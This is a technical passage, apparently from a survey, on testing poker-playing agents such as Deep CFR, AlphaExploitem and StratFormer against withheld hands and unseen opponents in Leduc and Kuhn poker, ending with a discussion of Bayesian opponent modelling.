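The text of the paper lists four withheld combinations: jack and king, jack and queen, queen and jack, and two queens. The label on the third plot has queen and king instead of queen and jack. The paper doesn't specify who holds the cards. Most likely, one is the player's own and the other is public, because an information set is missing from training only in that case. If the pair were the two players' private cards, an agent with a jack would still practise every decision, but never against a king.

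All three methods did worse when any of the combinations was withheld from training. The separate models were less exploitable than Deep CFR in every case. When the two queens were missing, Deep CFR failed to learn a coherent strategy, and the separate models' results varied widely from run to run.

Milec and colleagues plot exploitability on a logarithmic scale over 1,000 iterations and print no table of values. In three of the plots, the lowest mark on the scale is 0.1 chips, summed over both seats. In the plot for the two queens, the lowest mark is 1, which suggests that no method reached 0.1.

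Milec and colleagues conclude that separate models can generalise better than a single one. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the separate models already did much better than Deep CFR when nothing was withheld. It would be fairer to compare how much each method's exploitability rose above its own score with full training. The experiment also changed the type of model along with the number. Milec and colleagues had a version of Deep CFR with a single set of boosted trees, which beat the neural network in ordinary Leduc, but they left it out of the withheld-card runs.

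### Why two queens might be harder

Milec and colleagues suggest that the two queens may have caused so much trouble because they are strategically important. The table gives the chance of winning at showdown against a random opposing card, counting a tie as half a win.

| Player's card | Jack on the board | Queen on the board | King on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
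| Queen | 12.5% | 100% | 62.5% |
| King | 62.5% | 62.5% | 100% |

A pair of queens can't lose at showdown, but it is rare. A given player holds a queen with a queen on the board in 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15 of deals. A jack with a king on the board is twice as common, at 2/15, and accounts for 120 of the game's 936 information sets, compared with 60 for the pair of queens. If only frequency mattered, withholding the pair of queens from training would therefore do less harm than withholding the jack with a king on the board.

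But mistakes with the queens cost more than mistakes with the jack. Suppose each player has put in 3 chips and the opponent bets 4. Folding the queens loses 3 chips where calling would have won 7, a difference of 10. Calling with a jack when a king is on the board loses 4 chips more than folding if the opponent has a better hand, which three of the four remaining cards would give them. If every hand reached this point and the opponent bet only when betting was profitable, folding the queens would cost 10 × 1/15 = 0.67 chips per hand and calling with the jack would cost 4 × 3/4 × 2/15 = 0.4. This difference could make withholding the queens somewhat more damaging, but it hardly explains a collapse.

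These hands can also add only a limited amount to exploitability by themselves. A player with the queens wins at most 13 chips and loses at most 9, by folding to a raise in the largest pot. Replacing the best play of the queens with the worst therefore adds at most 22/15 ≈ 1.5 chips to the exploitability in each seat, or 2.9 on Milec and colleagues' scale. If withholding the queens raised exploitability by more than that, training must also have gone wrong on hands the agent did practise. For the jack and king, the limit is twice as high.

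How the program encodes the cards may also matter. Each card has its own input, which is 1 if the card is present and 0 otherwise, and no input shows that two cards match. A network can learn that two jacks or two kings are strong with nothing to indicate that two queens are similar. If it guessed by averaging the trained hands that share either card with the missing one, it would put the queens at 37.5 percent instead of 100 and fold them too often.

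The same crude guess is wrong for most of the other combinations. It gives about 69 percent for a jack with a king or queen on the board and 81 percent for a queen with a jack on the board, when the true figure for all three is 12.5 percent. That last error is bigger than the one for the two queens. But if the plot label is right and the third combination was queen and king, the guess would be 56 percent against a true 62.5. The two queens would then be the worst of the four, though only slightly worse than the two combinations with a jack.

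Training may also have been unstable for reasons unrelated to generalisation. *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) studies neural CFR in Kuhn and Leduc and identifies several risks, including training targets that keep shifting and policies that stop trying some actions. The published experiments withheld no pair other than the queens. Withholding the two jacks and then the two kings, with many random seeds each, would help to distinguish these explanations. If Deep CFR collapsed each time, the problem would affect pairs in general.

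### Designing a cleaner test

Suits don't affect who wins in Leduc, so an agent can train on hands equivalent to the withheld one. Withholding only the jack of spades with the king of spades leaves three equivalent jack-king combinations in training. If the encoding records only ranks, the agent would still see the "withheld" input during training. If it represents all six cards separately, the agent would only have to learn that suits are interchangeable, which is much easier than judging a new hand. All four jack-king combinations must therefore be removed, as must both versions of the pair of queens. Milec and colleagues count suits separately but describe the withheld hands by rank, which suggests that they removed every version.

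In Texas hold'em, suits matter because of flushes, but swapping two suits throughout a deal makes no strategic difference. Anyone withholding a hand from training would also have to withhold the hands that differ from it only by such swaps.

How the program removes the samples also matters. If it skips every deal in which a player's queen would pair the board, the agent trains in a different game, where queens never pair. In the first round, a queen's average share of the pot at showdown drops from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. An agent could learn this altered game perfectly and still undervalue queens before the public card appears, in situations it practised many times. The program could instead play these deals as normal and delete only the samples from the withheld information sets. A queen's first-round value would then depend partly on second-round play that the agent never trained.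 With either method, some errors appear outside the withheld hands.

A single exploitability figure for the full game combines all these errors, but Leduc is small enough for an experimenter to separate them. The experimenter can take an equilibrium policy, replace its choices at the withheld information sets with the agent's, and compute the exploitability of the result. Any exploitability then comes from errors on unseen hands. Using the agent's choices everywhere except the withheld information sets gives the errors on hands it practised. The two figures need not add up to the agent's total, because the best response to one set of errors may differ from the best response to both.

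Ordinary CFR is a useful control because its lookup table can't generalise. The table leaves the withheld information sets at their starting policy, which gives every legal action the same probability. A network that does no better than this on the withheld hands has shown no generalisation, however low its overall exploitability. A network may even do worse than the table. If it treats a pair of queens as a weak hand, it may fold them every time it faces a bet, while the table folds them one time in three.

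Training on a large game, such as abrupt dark Hex, leaves out most situations even when none are deliberately withheld. Milec and colleagues also tested Flop5 hold'em, a two-round version of Texas hold'em with about 8 billion information sets per player. Their neural baseline stored at most 124 million training samples, less than 2 percent of the number of information sets. Deep CFR with boosted trees beat the baseline by about 100 mbb/h in matches of two million hands each. These matches don't show how well either program played the hands missing from its training.

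### A simplified game as a training set

Before Deep CFR, researchers usually approached large games by solving a simplified version, called an abstraction. They grouped similar hands, computed a policy that treated all hands in a group alike, and used it in the full game. The simplified game served as the training set and the full game as the test.

In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested the assumption that a finer grouping gives a better policy. They solved simplified versions of Leduc and computed how exploitable Player 1's policy was in the full game. The table shows some of their results, converted to chips. A player with a simplified view also learns only whether the public card pairs their own, not its rank.

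| Player 1's view of the private card in training | Player 2's view in training | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| All three ranks | Full game | 0.11 |
| King or not | Full game | 0.14 |
| No information | Full game | 0.44 |
| King or not | King or not | 0.54 |
| All three ranks | All three ranks | 0.72 |
| Full game | All three ranks | 0.98 |

When neither player could tell a jack from a queen, Player 1's policy had an exploitability of 0.54 chips. When both players could distinguish all three ranks, it rose to 0.72. The policy was even more exploitable when Player 1 had a full view of the game but trained against a restricted opponent. It was less than half as exploitable when Player 1 couldn't see their own card until the public card appeared but trained against an unrestricted opponent.

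Waugh and colleagues explain this with a small matrix game. Option A gives the player 7, 2, 8 or 0, depending on which of four replies the opponent chooses, and option B gives 7, 10, 5 or 6. Suppose the opponent can choose only the third reply in training. A player who has only option B will get at least 5 in the full game. A player who also has option A will choose it to exploit this restriction, because it gives 8 in training, but in the full game the opponent can reduce this to 0.

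A simplified game may also have several equilibria that are not equally exploitable in the full game. When Player 1 was unrestricted and Player 2 could not tell queens from kings, the solver returned a policy with an exploitability of 0.69 chips, although another equilibrium of the same simplified game had 0.47. Choosing better among equilibria would not have removed the problem, because even the best equilibrium when both players could distinguish all three ranks was worse than the one the solver happened to find when both could tell only whether a card was a king.

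Refining Player 1's view cannot make its worst case worse if Player 2 has the full game during training. Solving then finds the policy with the best worst case among those Player 1 can express, and a finer view only adds policies to that set. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) restates this theorem and notes that it fails when the other player's view is simplified as well. The theorem was hard to apply in a game the size of Texas hold'em because nobody could store an unrestricted opponent's policy.

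In limit Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found in 2011 that finer groupings lowered exploitability fairly consistently, so the pathologies seen in Leduc were not common there. But solving a simplified game for longer could make the policy worse. Its exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly, even as it kept falling in the simplified game. Johanson and colleagues compared this to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. They also found that giving the winner a 7 percent bonus in the simplified game produced a policy that was slightly less exploitable in the full game, at 227 mbb/h instead of 235.

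Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) measured the overfitting in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*. With one grouping of hands, the exploitability of ordinary CFR's strategy fell to 277 mbb/h after about 45 minutes on a 48-core machine, then rose to 305. With another grouping, it rose from 241 to 289. Their remedy, CFR-BR, simplifies the game for only one player and has the opponent use best responses from the full game. It computes most of the opponent's policy as needed and then discards it, which reduces the memory needed for the opponent from 140 terabytes to about 1 gigabyte.

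With the same two groupings, CFR-BR reached 93 and 61 mbb/h, so the groupings allowed much safer policies than ordinary training had found. In direct matches, though, the CFR-BR policies lost to the ordinary ones by roughly 17 to 26 mbb/h, so anyone judging the methods by those matches would have preferred the overfitted policies.

Later work has mostly tried to improve the grouping or to learn it. *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) starts with a coarse version of the game and restores information until the policy is close to optimal in the original game. Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid hand-made groupings because choosing a good one requires knowing the equilibrium it is meant to help find. In Deep CFR, the network learns the similarities between hands during training, so withholding cards is a natural way to test it.

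Learned groupings still depend on how much detail the model can represent. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) describes a system that learns a simplified game, solves it and transfers the policy to the original. In a five-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, the learned simplification matched the original's structure once it had enough capacity. When the simplification was poor, a separately learned estimate of each position's value could correct some of the resulting mistakes.

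## Testing against opponents not met in training

An agent may have practised every hand in a game and still play well only against the opponents it practised with. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this dependence in laser tag, a video game in which two agents with a limited view score points by hitting each other with a light beam. They trained several pairs of agents in the same way, changing only the random seed. On the simplest map, two agents from the same pair scored 30.44 points between them per game, while two from different pairs, which had never met, scored 20.03.

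Lanctot and colleagues arrange such results in a grid, the joint policy correlation matrix, with a row for each first player and a column for each second player. The diagonal holds the pairs that trained together. If *D̄* is the average of the diagonal and *Ō* the average of all the other cells, the proportional loss from meeting a stranger is

$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}$$

The loss was 34 percent on the simplest laser tag map and rose to 63 and 72 percent on maps where the agents saw less of their surroundings. In two other games, where the agents collected apples or walked to a destination, the loss was 0.3 and 2.2 percent, presumably because success there hardly depended on coordination. Training against a mixture of earlier policies instead of a single partner cut the loss to 5.5 percent on the simplest laser tag map and 15 percent on the hardest.

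The formula doesn't work for poker. The two players' winnings add up to zero in every cell of the grid, so *D̄* and *Ō* are both zero. Recording only the first player's winnings doesn't help. If the first players do worse on average against unfamiliar opponents than against the opponents they trained with, the second players must do better by the same amount, so the grid can never show that both sides have overfitted. A poker test needs a fixed set of opponents and a benchmark for how much can be won from each.

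In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues measured exploitability and played matches against fixed opponents: a random player and two players based on CFR. Neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability than PSRO, the pool-based method they introduced, but PSRO won more from the fixed opponents.

### Building a pool of opponents

The simplest way to get opponents is to write them by hand, as a table of probabilities for each situation. The Leduc pool in *AlphaExploitem* includes the maniac described earlier and a "nit" that immediately folds any jack. Such players are easy to interpret, and they make the gross mistakes of weak players. Holding out one member of this pool tests whether the agent can cope with another style that the same author thought of.

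A second method starts from an equilibrium policy and shifts its probabilities. Caen and colleagues convert each action's probability to log-odds, add random noise and a bias towards calling, folding or raising, and convert back. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent and one of 90 percent to 96 percent. The experimenter can set the strength of the bias and produce as many opponents as needed. But unless the experimenter also changes the direction or strength of the bias, a new opponent from the same program tests only whether the agent can handle different random noise.

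Past checkpoints, copies of an agent saved during training, need no extra training and range from beginners to experts. They show whether an agent can deal with different levels of skill, but copies from a single run may share the same habits. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), a study of agents that cook together in a video game, therefore tested agents with checkpoints from other runs, which also varied in network architecture. It also paired them with a model that imitated human players, as a stand-in for people, and with untrained networks, to test how well they coped with low-skilled partners.

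Independently trained agents most closely resemble the unfamiliar opponents an agent might meet in practice. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) distinguishes partners trained separately by the same algorithm from partners trained by a different one. The laser tag grid includes only partners trained by the same algorithm, so its off-diagonal cells measure how much an agent depends on one training run, but not how much it depends on the algorithm.

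### AlphaExploitem: learning from earlier hands

An equilibrium policy plays every hand as if it were the first against that opponent. *AlphaExploitem* describes an agent that keeps a record of the session and adjusts to its opponent. One part of its network processes the current cards and another the current betting, as in AlphaHoldem, the poker program it builds on. A third part, a transformer, processes the record of completed hands. It encodes each past hand as a list of numbers, then combines these lists into a description of the session so far. The network uses the output of all three parts to choose an action. The transformer never receives the current hand, so an experimenter can switch it off without hiding any cards or bets that the agent needs for its current decision.

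The agent trained with PPO against three groups of opponents: a small league of its strongest past versions, a larger store of other past versions, and the hand-written styles. In Leduc, it trained against eight of these styles, and the test used twelve others. The table gives the agent's average winnings per hand over eight training runs, along with the results of an equilibrium player and a best response.

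| | Eight training styles | Twelve held-out styles |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with its record of past hands | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Same agent with the record hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equilibrium player | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Best response to each style | 1.53 | 1.92 |

The paper gives the agent's winnings in big blinds and the equilibrium player's in chips, but one big blind equals one chip there, as the folding player's losses showed earlier.

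The agent won more than twice as much as the equilibrium player against both the training styles and the held-out styles. It still lost some ground in generalising, winning 72 percent of the best-response total from the training styles but 60 percent from the held-out ones. Its average winnings were slightly higher against the held-out styles because those opponents are weaker.

The same calculation gives 27 and 28 percent for the equilibrium player, although it doesn't adapt to anybody. A better measure of adaptation is how much of the gap between the equilibrium result and the best response the agent closed. It closed 62 percent of the gap against the training styles and 45 percent against the held-out ones. The agent thus adapted substantially to opponents it had not met, but clearly less than to the training styles.

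### What hiding the record isolates

*AlphaExploitem* tests one trained network twice, with and without the record. Comparing two separately trained agents would mix the effect of the record with differences in training. Here the weights, the opponents and the information about the current hand are the same in both tests, so the difference of 0.56 chips on the training styles and 0.64 on the held-out ones must come from having the record when the network makes decisions.

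Without the record, the agent won about as much from the held-out styles as an equilibrium player did. Nearly all of its advantage over equilibrium against new opponents therefore depends on what it observed during the session. If it had learned one aggressive policy that beats weak players, hiding the record would have made little difference. The paper describes the agent's result without the record as noticeably above equilibrium against both the training and held-out styles, but its figures support this only for the training styles.

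The gap between the agent's results with and without its record is closer to an upper bound on the record's contribution, because a network that has learned to rely on a record may play worse without it than a network that never had one. *AlphaExploitem* treats the gap as a lower bound, though the error may be small in practice. A baseline without the transformer, trained only against past versions of itself, won about 0.5 from the training styles, compared with 0.54 for the full agent with its record hidden.

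Another control would be to give the agent the record of a different opponent. The network would then receive the kind of input it was trained on, but from the wrong player. If the agent won less from a maniac when given a cautious player's history than when given no history, this would show that it relies on the particular habits in the record.

Neither test shows how the agent uses the record. It may estimate how often this opponent bluffs and calls, or it may match the opponent to the most similar of the eight training styles and play the counter-strategy it learned for that style. Either method would produce a large gap when the record is hidden, but the second would fail against an opponent unlike any of the eight.

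### Why winnings need a ceiling

In Kuhn poker, *AlphaExploitem* divided the agent's winnings from each of the seven held-out styles by the amount that a best response would win. The average share rose steadily during training. The average winnings before this division hardly changed, which on its own would look like a failure to generalise.

The two curves differ because there is little to win from some of the opponents. Best-response winnings range from 0.439 chips a hand down to 0.001, the latter against an opponent who plays almost at equilibrium. If the agent learns to win another 0.05 chips a hand from an opponent who can be beaten by at most 0.117, it gains 43 percent of the winnings available from that opponent. The average over seven opponents rises by only 0.007 chips, which would be barely visible on a plot.

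By the end of training, the agent won 0.38 chips a hand from the Kuhn training styles and 0.10 from the held-out ones. The average ceilings are 0.41 and 0.20, so it won about 94 and 49 percent of the chips available. About half of the drop in chips reflects the lower ceiling, so the chip figures alone would exaggerate the difference between the groups. The percentages alone would hide how little the agent won from the held-out styles.

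Shares are unreliable when the ceiling is close to zero. Against the near-equilibrium player, a chance result of 0.01 chips would count as ten times the ceiling, so *AlphaExploitem* leaves this player out of the averaged shares. Another solution is to divide the total winnings against all opponents by the total of their ceilings, which gives the most weight to the opponents with the most to lose. A high share also doesn't always show skill at adapting. One of the Kuhn training styles always bets the queen and never bets the king. The equilibrium player wins 0.166 chips a hand from it, 76 percent of the 0.217 ceiling, without adapting to its play.

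### StratFormer: between equilibrium and best response

Caen and colleagues' agent, StratFormer, also uses a transformer to adapt during a session in Leduc. Its input includes running counts of how often the opponent has folded, called and raised, overall and in particular situations such as facing a raise. One output gives the agent's policy and another predicts the opponent's next action. In the first phase of training, the agent plays the equilibrium policy and learns only to predict the opponent's actions. In the second phase, it learns to move away from equilibrium towards a best response.

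How far it should move depends on the exploitability *ε* of the training opponent, which the program can compute exactly. For each decision, the training target gives a weight of *λ* to the equilibrium policy and 1 − *λ* to the best response, where

$$\lambda(\varepsilon)=0.35\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\varepsilon}{0.40}\right)$$

The target policy mixes the equilibrium policy with a best response to the opponent. The equilibrium policy has a weight of only 0.35 even against a perfect opponent, falling to 0.175 at an exploitability of 0.20 and to zero at 0.40 or more. During a test the agent doesn't know the opponent's exploitability, so it has to infer from the observed hands how much weight to give the equilibrium policy.

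Caen and colleagues trained StratFormer against 50 opponents made by shifting the equilibrium policy, and tested it against twelve others, which have six styles, each in a mild and a strong version. The table shows how many more big blinds per hand the agent won than an equilibrium player dealt the same cards. The equilibrium player roughly breaks even with all twelve, so an opponent's exploitability is the most the agent could gain.

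| Style | Mild: exploitability | Mild: gain | Strong: exploitability | Strong: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maniac | 0.46 | +0.173 | 1.26 | +0.821 |
| Loose aggressive | 0.25 | −0.020 | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Passive | 0.15 | −0.058 | 0.33 | +0.139 |
| Nit | 0.34 | −0.021 | 0.48 | +0.084 |
| Tight passive | 0.33 | +0.071 | 0.53 | +0.046 |
| Over-caller | 0.23 | −0.171 | 0.53 | +0.013 |

The paper's main result is an average gain of +0.106 across twelve opponents. The strong maniac accounts for 0.821 of the 1.270 total, or 65 percent, and without it the average falls to +0.041. The agent won 65 percent of what was available from the strong maniac, but only about 11 percent from the other eleven together. It gained nothing on average against the six mild opponents (−0.004). Each gain comes from only three trials, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

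StratFormer did badly against the mild over-caller, a player who calls somewhat too often. A best response would win 0.23 a hand from this player, but StratFormer lost 0.165, which was 0.171 worse than the equilibrium player's small win. Caen and colleagues suggest that the agent bluffs too much against someone who rarely folds. The training schedule may also have contributed, because the training target still puts 85 percent of its weight on the best response at an exploitability of 0.23. A best response to a slight weakness can be an extreme policy, since it always chooses the better action even when the difference is small. An agent that misjudges which way a mild opponent leans can therefore lose a lot by playing what it takes to be the best response.

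More caution in training did not solve the problem. When Caen and colleagues raised the maximum weight of the equilibrium policy to 0.70 and applied it to a wider range of opponents, the average gain fell to +0.009. In a version that skipped the first phase and always aimed for the best response, the average gain was +0.102, almost the same as with the schedule, but the loss against an equilibrium player rose from 0.050 to 0.101. They ran these comparisons with fewer hands than the main test, but the schedule and the separate phases seem mainly to limit losses to good players and to do little to increase winnings from weak ones.

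### How new were the new opponents?

The twelve StratFormer test opponents come from the same program as the 50 training opponents. Training used bias strengths from 0 to 1, and the test used 0.35 and 0.70. Both groups covered the same range of exploitability. The agent had not met the particular random noise in each test opponent's policy. The results show that it didn't just memorise 50 players, but the test opponents are not out of distribution.

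The program also leaves out outright blunders, because it skews the equilibrium policy only where that policy mixes actions. None of the 62 opponents ever folds a hand that an equilibrium player would always keep, though many weak human players do. An agent could therefore do well against all 62 without ever having faced such a mistake.

The held-out styles in *AlphaExploitem* are more varied, though one is a maniac that raises 75 percent of the time instead of 95. The "pair bluffer" seems more original, since it mostly checks when it has a pair and bets when it has nothing. In the second round, it bets roughly 70 percent of the time when nobody has bet yet, and only about 3 percent of those bets are made with a pair. The right response is to call far more often than usual, which is also the right response to a maniac. The agent may therefore win so much from the pair bluffer by using something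 it learned in training.

A calculation in Kuhn poker shows that an agent can do nearly as well as a best response against a held-out player by recognising a weakness it met in training. The held-out player nearly always checks when acting first and then folds to any bet, even with the king. When acting second, it plays the equilibrium policy. A best response wins 0.439 chips a hand from it. The training styles include a player who always folds, and the best response to that player is to bet at every opportunity. An agent that does this, and otherwise follows the equilibrium policy, wins 0.911 chips a hand when the held-out player acts first and loses 0.111 when that player acts second. Its average of 0.400 is 91 percent of what the best response wins.

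The Kuhn result is also flawed because *AlphaExploitem* chose the combination of batch size, learning rate and episode length that won the most from the held-out styles. These opponents had no part in training, but they influenced which agent the paper reports. The paper doesn't describe such a selection for Leduc.

Nearly all the test opponents in both studies also play a fixed policy. The hand-written styles in Leduc ignore earlier betting in the hand, and no test opponent in either study reacts to how the agent has been playing. The agent's picture of such an opponent becomes more accurate as the session goes on. A real player, by contrast, would start to bluff after noticing that the agent folded too often.

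These results suggest only that both agents can adapt to fixed players who resemble the ones they trained with, and StratFormer needs the player's habits to be pronounced. It is not known how either agent would do against a different kind of player, and results against players from the training pool are a poor guide. Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, found that methods that describe an opponent using a fixed library of policies did very well in Leduc when the library could represent the opponent, but did no better than assuming random play when it couldn't.

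### A stronger test: hold out a whole style

A more demanding test would remove an entire family of styles from training. To hold out aggressive players in Leduc, the experimenter would leave out the maniac and every other hand-written style that raises too much, then test against all of them. The eight training styles in *AlphaExploitem* could be divided into about four families. Training once without each family, with eight seeds each time and the reported 12 hours per seed, would take 384 hours on one graphics processor.

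The experimenter could also check in advance whether the held-out family is new by generalising the Kuhn calculation above. In Leduc, a computer can find the best response to each training style and calculate exactly how much it wins from each held-out style. For each held-out style, the highest of these results is what an agent could earn by recognising the most useful training style and playing the response it learned for that style. If this is close to the ceiling, the held-out style tests recognition. If it is far below the ceiling and the agent still does well, the agent must have worked out something about the new opponent.

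A poor score could still come from a lack of practice with large pots rather than from misjudging the opponent. Running the test with and without the record of past hands would help distinguish the two, because both versions face the same large pots. If the record brings a large gain, the agent is adapting to the opponent even if it plays those pots poorly.

### Hold out a whole generating method

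Opponents from one program may share features that nobody intended, such as never making an outright blunder. The remedy is to train on opponents made one way and test on opponents made another way. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, did this in a cooperative game where one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other controls its side thrusters. They produced partners by four methods, trained a separate group of agents with the partners from each method, and tested every group with new partners from all four.

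Agents trained with self-play checkpoints scored 280 points with new partners of the same kind and 233 with the other three kinds. For agents trained with a population of other learners, the scores were 278 and 243. If Simmons and colleagues had tested only with new partners from the same method, they would have missed both drops. But one of the four methods gave the partners slow reactions and imperfect perception, and every group of agents did worst with them. The published averages imply that, without these partners, the drops shrink from 48 to about 23 points and from 35 to about 10, so they account for more than half of each apparent failure to generalise. In Leduc, where the best possible score against each opponent is known, an experimenter could correct for such differences in difficulty.

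Pairing agents with partners trained by a different method does not always make a test harder. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained agents for the cooperative game Yokai, using 11 versions of one algorithm that differed in details such as the type of network. The agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from different runs of the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions, so the second test was about as hard as the first. However, the algorithm was designed to stop agents from settling on arbitrary conventions, and the study covers only one game. Wolski and colleagues also excluded 11 other versions because those agents played poorly even with the partners they had trained with.

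Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, come closest to such a test in Leduc. They built two sets of twelve opponents. Players in the "concentrated" set follow the equilibrium policy except for one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. Players in the "diffuse" set deviate slightly at many decisions, much like StratFormer's opponents. Li and Huang used one set to choose how strongly one of their methods should exploit opponents, then kept that setting for the other set. The same setting came out best whichever set they used to choose it, but the winnings differed greatly between the sets, which an average over both would have hidden. The method won 0.370 chips a hand from the concentrated set and 0.017 from the diffuse set, where it made a reliable profit against only two of the twelve players. A best response wins between 0.20 and 1.84 chips from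 the diffuse players, so there was plenty to gain, but sessions of 800 hands seldom provided enough evidence of small, widespread deviations for the method to act on them.

Li and Huang also tested against players that nobody had designed to be weak. They trained twelve liar's dice opponents with a sampled form of CFR, stopping early at four points. They fixed the training lengths and random seeds before the test, so they could not pick opponents that suited their method.

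### Opponents that change during play

A player who knows how an agent adapts can set a trap for it, and tests against a fixed pool of opponents can't reveal this risk. One of the opponents in Li and Huang plays badly until the agent starts to exploit it, then switches to a best response. Another computes a new best response every time the agent changes its policy. A version of their agent without any limit on risk lost 1.25 chips a hand to the first and 1.79 to the second, while a player who folds to every bet loses only 1. A third opponent plays the equilibrium policy for 400 hands and then begins to make mistakes, which tests whether an agent still responds to mistakes after a long stretch with nothing to exploit.

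The only changing opponent in *AlphaExploitem* is a Kuhn player that switches every 50 hands between the maniac and the player who always folds. The agent meets both in training, so it only has to notice the switch. The paper's ceiling for this opponent, 0.333 chips a hand, is what a best response wins from a single fixed policy halfway between the two. An agent that always knew which one it was facing could win 1 chip a hand from the player who always folds and 0.25 from the maniac. That averages 0.625 chips a hand, or 188 percent of the published ceiling.

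If the opponent changes strategy during a session, evaluators have to compute the ceiling on winnings separately for each phase. They should also report winnings hand by hand around each switch, because an agent that adjusts within ten hands can have the same session average as one that never adjusts but wins heavily in the phases that suit it.

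## Modelling an opponent and exploiting it safely

The networks in the previous section learned to adapt through training, and an experimenter can only guess what they infer about an opponent. An agent can instead estimate the opponent's policy from the hands it has seen and compute a response to that estimate. The experimenter can then measure how far the estimate is from the real policy and how much the response would lose if the estimate were wrong.

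### What a fold hides

Players show their cards only at a showdown, so the hands an agent sees in full are a biased sample. For example, an agent in the first seat of Kuhn poker may want to know how often its opponent calls a bet with the queen. After betting, the agent sees the opponent's queen only if the opponent calls, so an estimate from showdowns alone would be 100 percent even if the opponent usually folds.

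The missing information comes from the folds. Suppose the agent bets with the king, and the opponent is equally likely to have the jack, which it always folds, or the queen, with which it calls at rate ξ. The agent sees a queen at showdown with probability ξ/2. It sees a fold with probability 1/2 + (1 − ξ)/2 = 1 − ξ/2, where the first term is for the jack and the second for the queen. If the opponent calls twice and folds ten times in twelve such hands, the likelihood of the record is proportional to (ξ/2)²(1 − ξ/2)¹⁰. This is highest at ξ = 1/3, which is also the equilibrium rate.

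Southey and colleagues, who introduced Leduc, did so in a paper that applies this calculation to whole policies. They start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the policies an opponent might have, and update it after every hand. If β is a candidate policy and *O* is the record of hands so far, then

$$P(\beta\mid O)\;\propto\;P(\beta)\;\prod_{\text{showdowns}}\Big[\prod_i \beta_i(D)\Big]\;\prod_{\text{folds}}\Big[\sum_{D'}\prod_i \beta_i(D')\Big]$$

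Here β<sub>i</sub>(*D*) is the probability that β gives the opponent's *i*-th action in that hand if the opponent holds card *D*. After a fold, the sum runs over every card *D′* the opponent could have held. The probabilities of the deal and of the agent's own actions drop out because they are the same for every candidate.

The Leduc prior treats each information set separately and is centred on equal probabilities for folding, calling and raising. The agent therefore learns nothing about how the opponent plays a queen from seeing how it plays a king. Such a prior would be useless in Texas hold'em, where an agent practically never meets the same information set twice. For that game, an expert defined a prior with ten parameters, such as how often the opponent bluffs compared with an equilibrium player, so that the agent can learn about many situations from each hand.

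### Choosing a response to an uncertain estimate

The updated distribution still leaves many policies possible. Southey and colleagues compare three ways of responding. The Bayesian best response earns the most on average over the distribution. The second method plays a best response to the single most probable policy, which can do badly if several quite different policies are nearly as probable. Thompson's method draws one policy at random according to the current probabilities and plays a best response to it, so the agent sometimes tests less likely explanations of the opponent's play.

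An exact calculation over all policies would have taken too much computation, so Southey and colleagues' program drew 1,000 candidate policies from the prior at the start of each trial and updated only their weights. Each Leduc trial lasted 200 hands, and the results were averaged over 1,000 trials per pairing. Against opponents drawn from the same prior, all three methods won more than an equilibrium player and more than Vexbot, an earlier program that models opponents by counting their actions. Southey and colleagues point out that this is the best possible case for a Bayesian method, because the prior is correct.

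The three methods differed little because they were soon responding to almost the same policy. When the opponent was an equilibrium player, one of the 1,000 candidates came to dominate the rest in fewer than 20 hands. That is enough play to find the best-fitting candidate, but not to identify a policy with hundreds of separate probabilities. This limits what the comparison shows, since a larger sample of candidates would have kept more of them plausible for longer.

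Vexbot's results also show how any agent that learns while it plays can get stuck with a wrong model of its opponent. Without a prior, Vexbot could predict from a few early showdowns that its opponent always had the winning hand. It then folded, which ended the hands before the showdowns that would have corrected the mistake. Playing more hands doesn't help in this case, because the agent's own policy determines what it observes.

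### How much an agent can learn in a few hundred hands

People rarely play more than a few hundred hands against one opponent. To test what an agent can learn in that time, Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, used Kuhn poker, which makes the task about as easy as possible. After they removed plainly inferior actions, Player 2's policy had only two unknown numbers: the rate ξ of calling with the queen and the rate η of bluffing with the jack after a check.

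Player 1 can choose a best response without knowing the exact values of ξ and η. A best response bets the jack if ξ is below 1/3, calls with the queen if η is above 1/3, and bets the king if ξ is greater than η. These three comparisons divide the possible opponents into six regions, each with its own best response. Hoehn and colleagues chose one opponent from each region. Their agent explored for a set number of hands, then played a best response to its estimate of the opponent for the rest of the match.

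One typical opponent had η = 0.17 and ξ = 0.20. Against it, a best response wins about 0.043 chips a hand, while an equilibrium policy loses 0.056. The agent needed about 200 hands of exploration before its response came close to the maximum, and several hundred against most of the other opponents. A second agent, which built no model and chose among seven fixed policies by their past winnings, had still not come close to the maximum after 900 hands.

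Learning just two numbers takes many hands because the estimates are noisy. The exploring agent always bets the jack, always calls with the queen and bets the king half the time, so the opponent holds the queen and faces a bet in a quarter of all hands. That gives about 12 decisions in 50 hands, and the standard error of a rate of 0.20 is then about 0.11, nearly as large as its distance of 0.13 from the boundary at 1/3. After 200 hands, the standard error is about 0.06. The true errors are larger because some of the folded cards could have been jacks.

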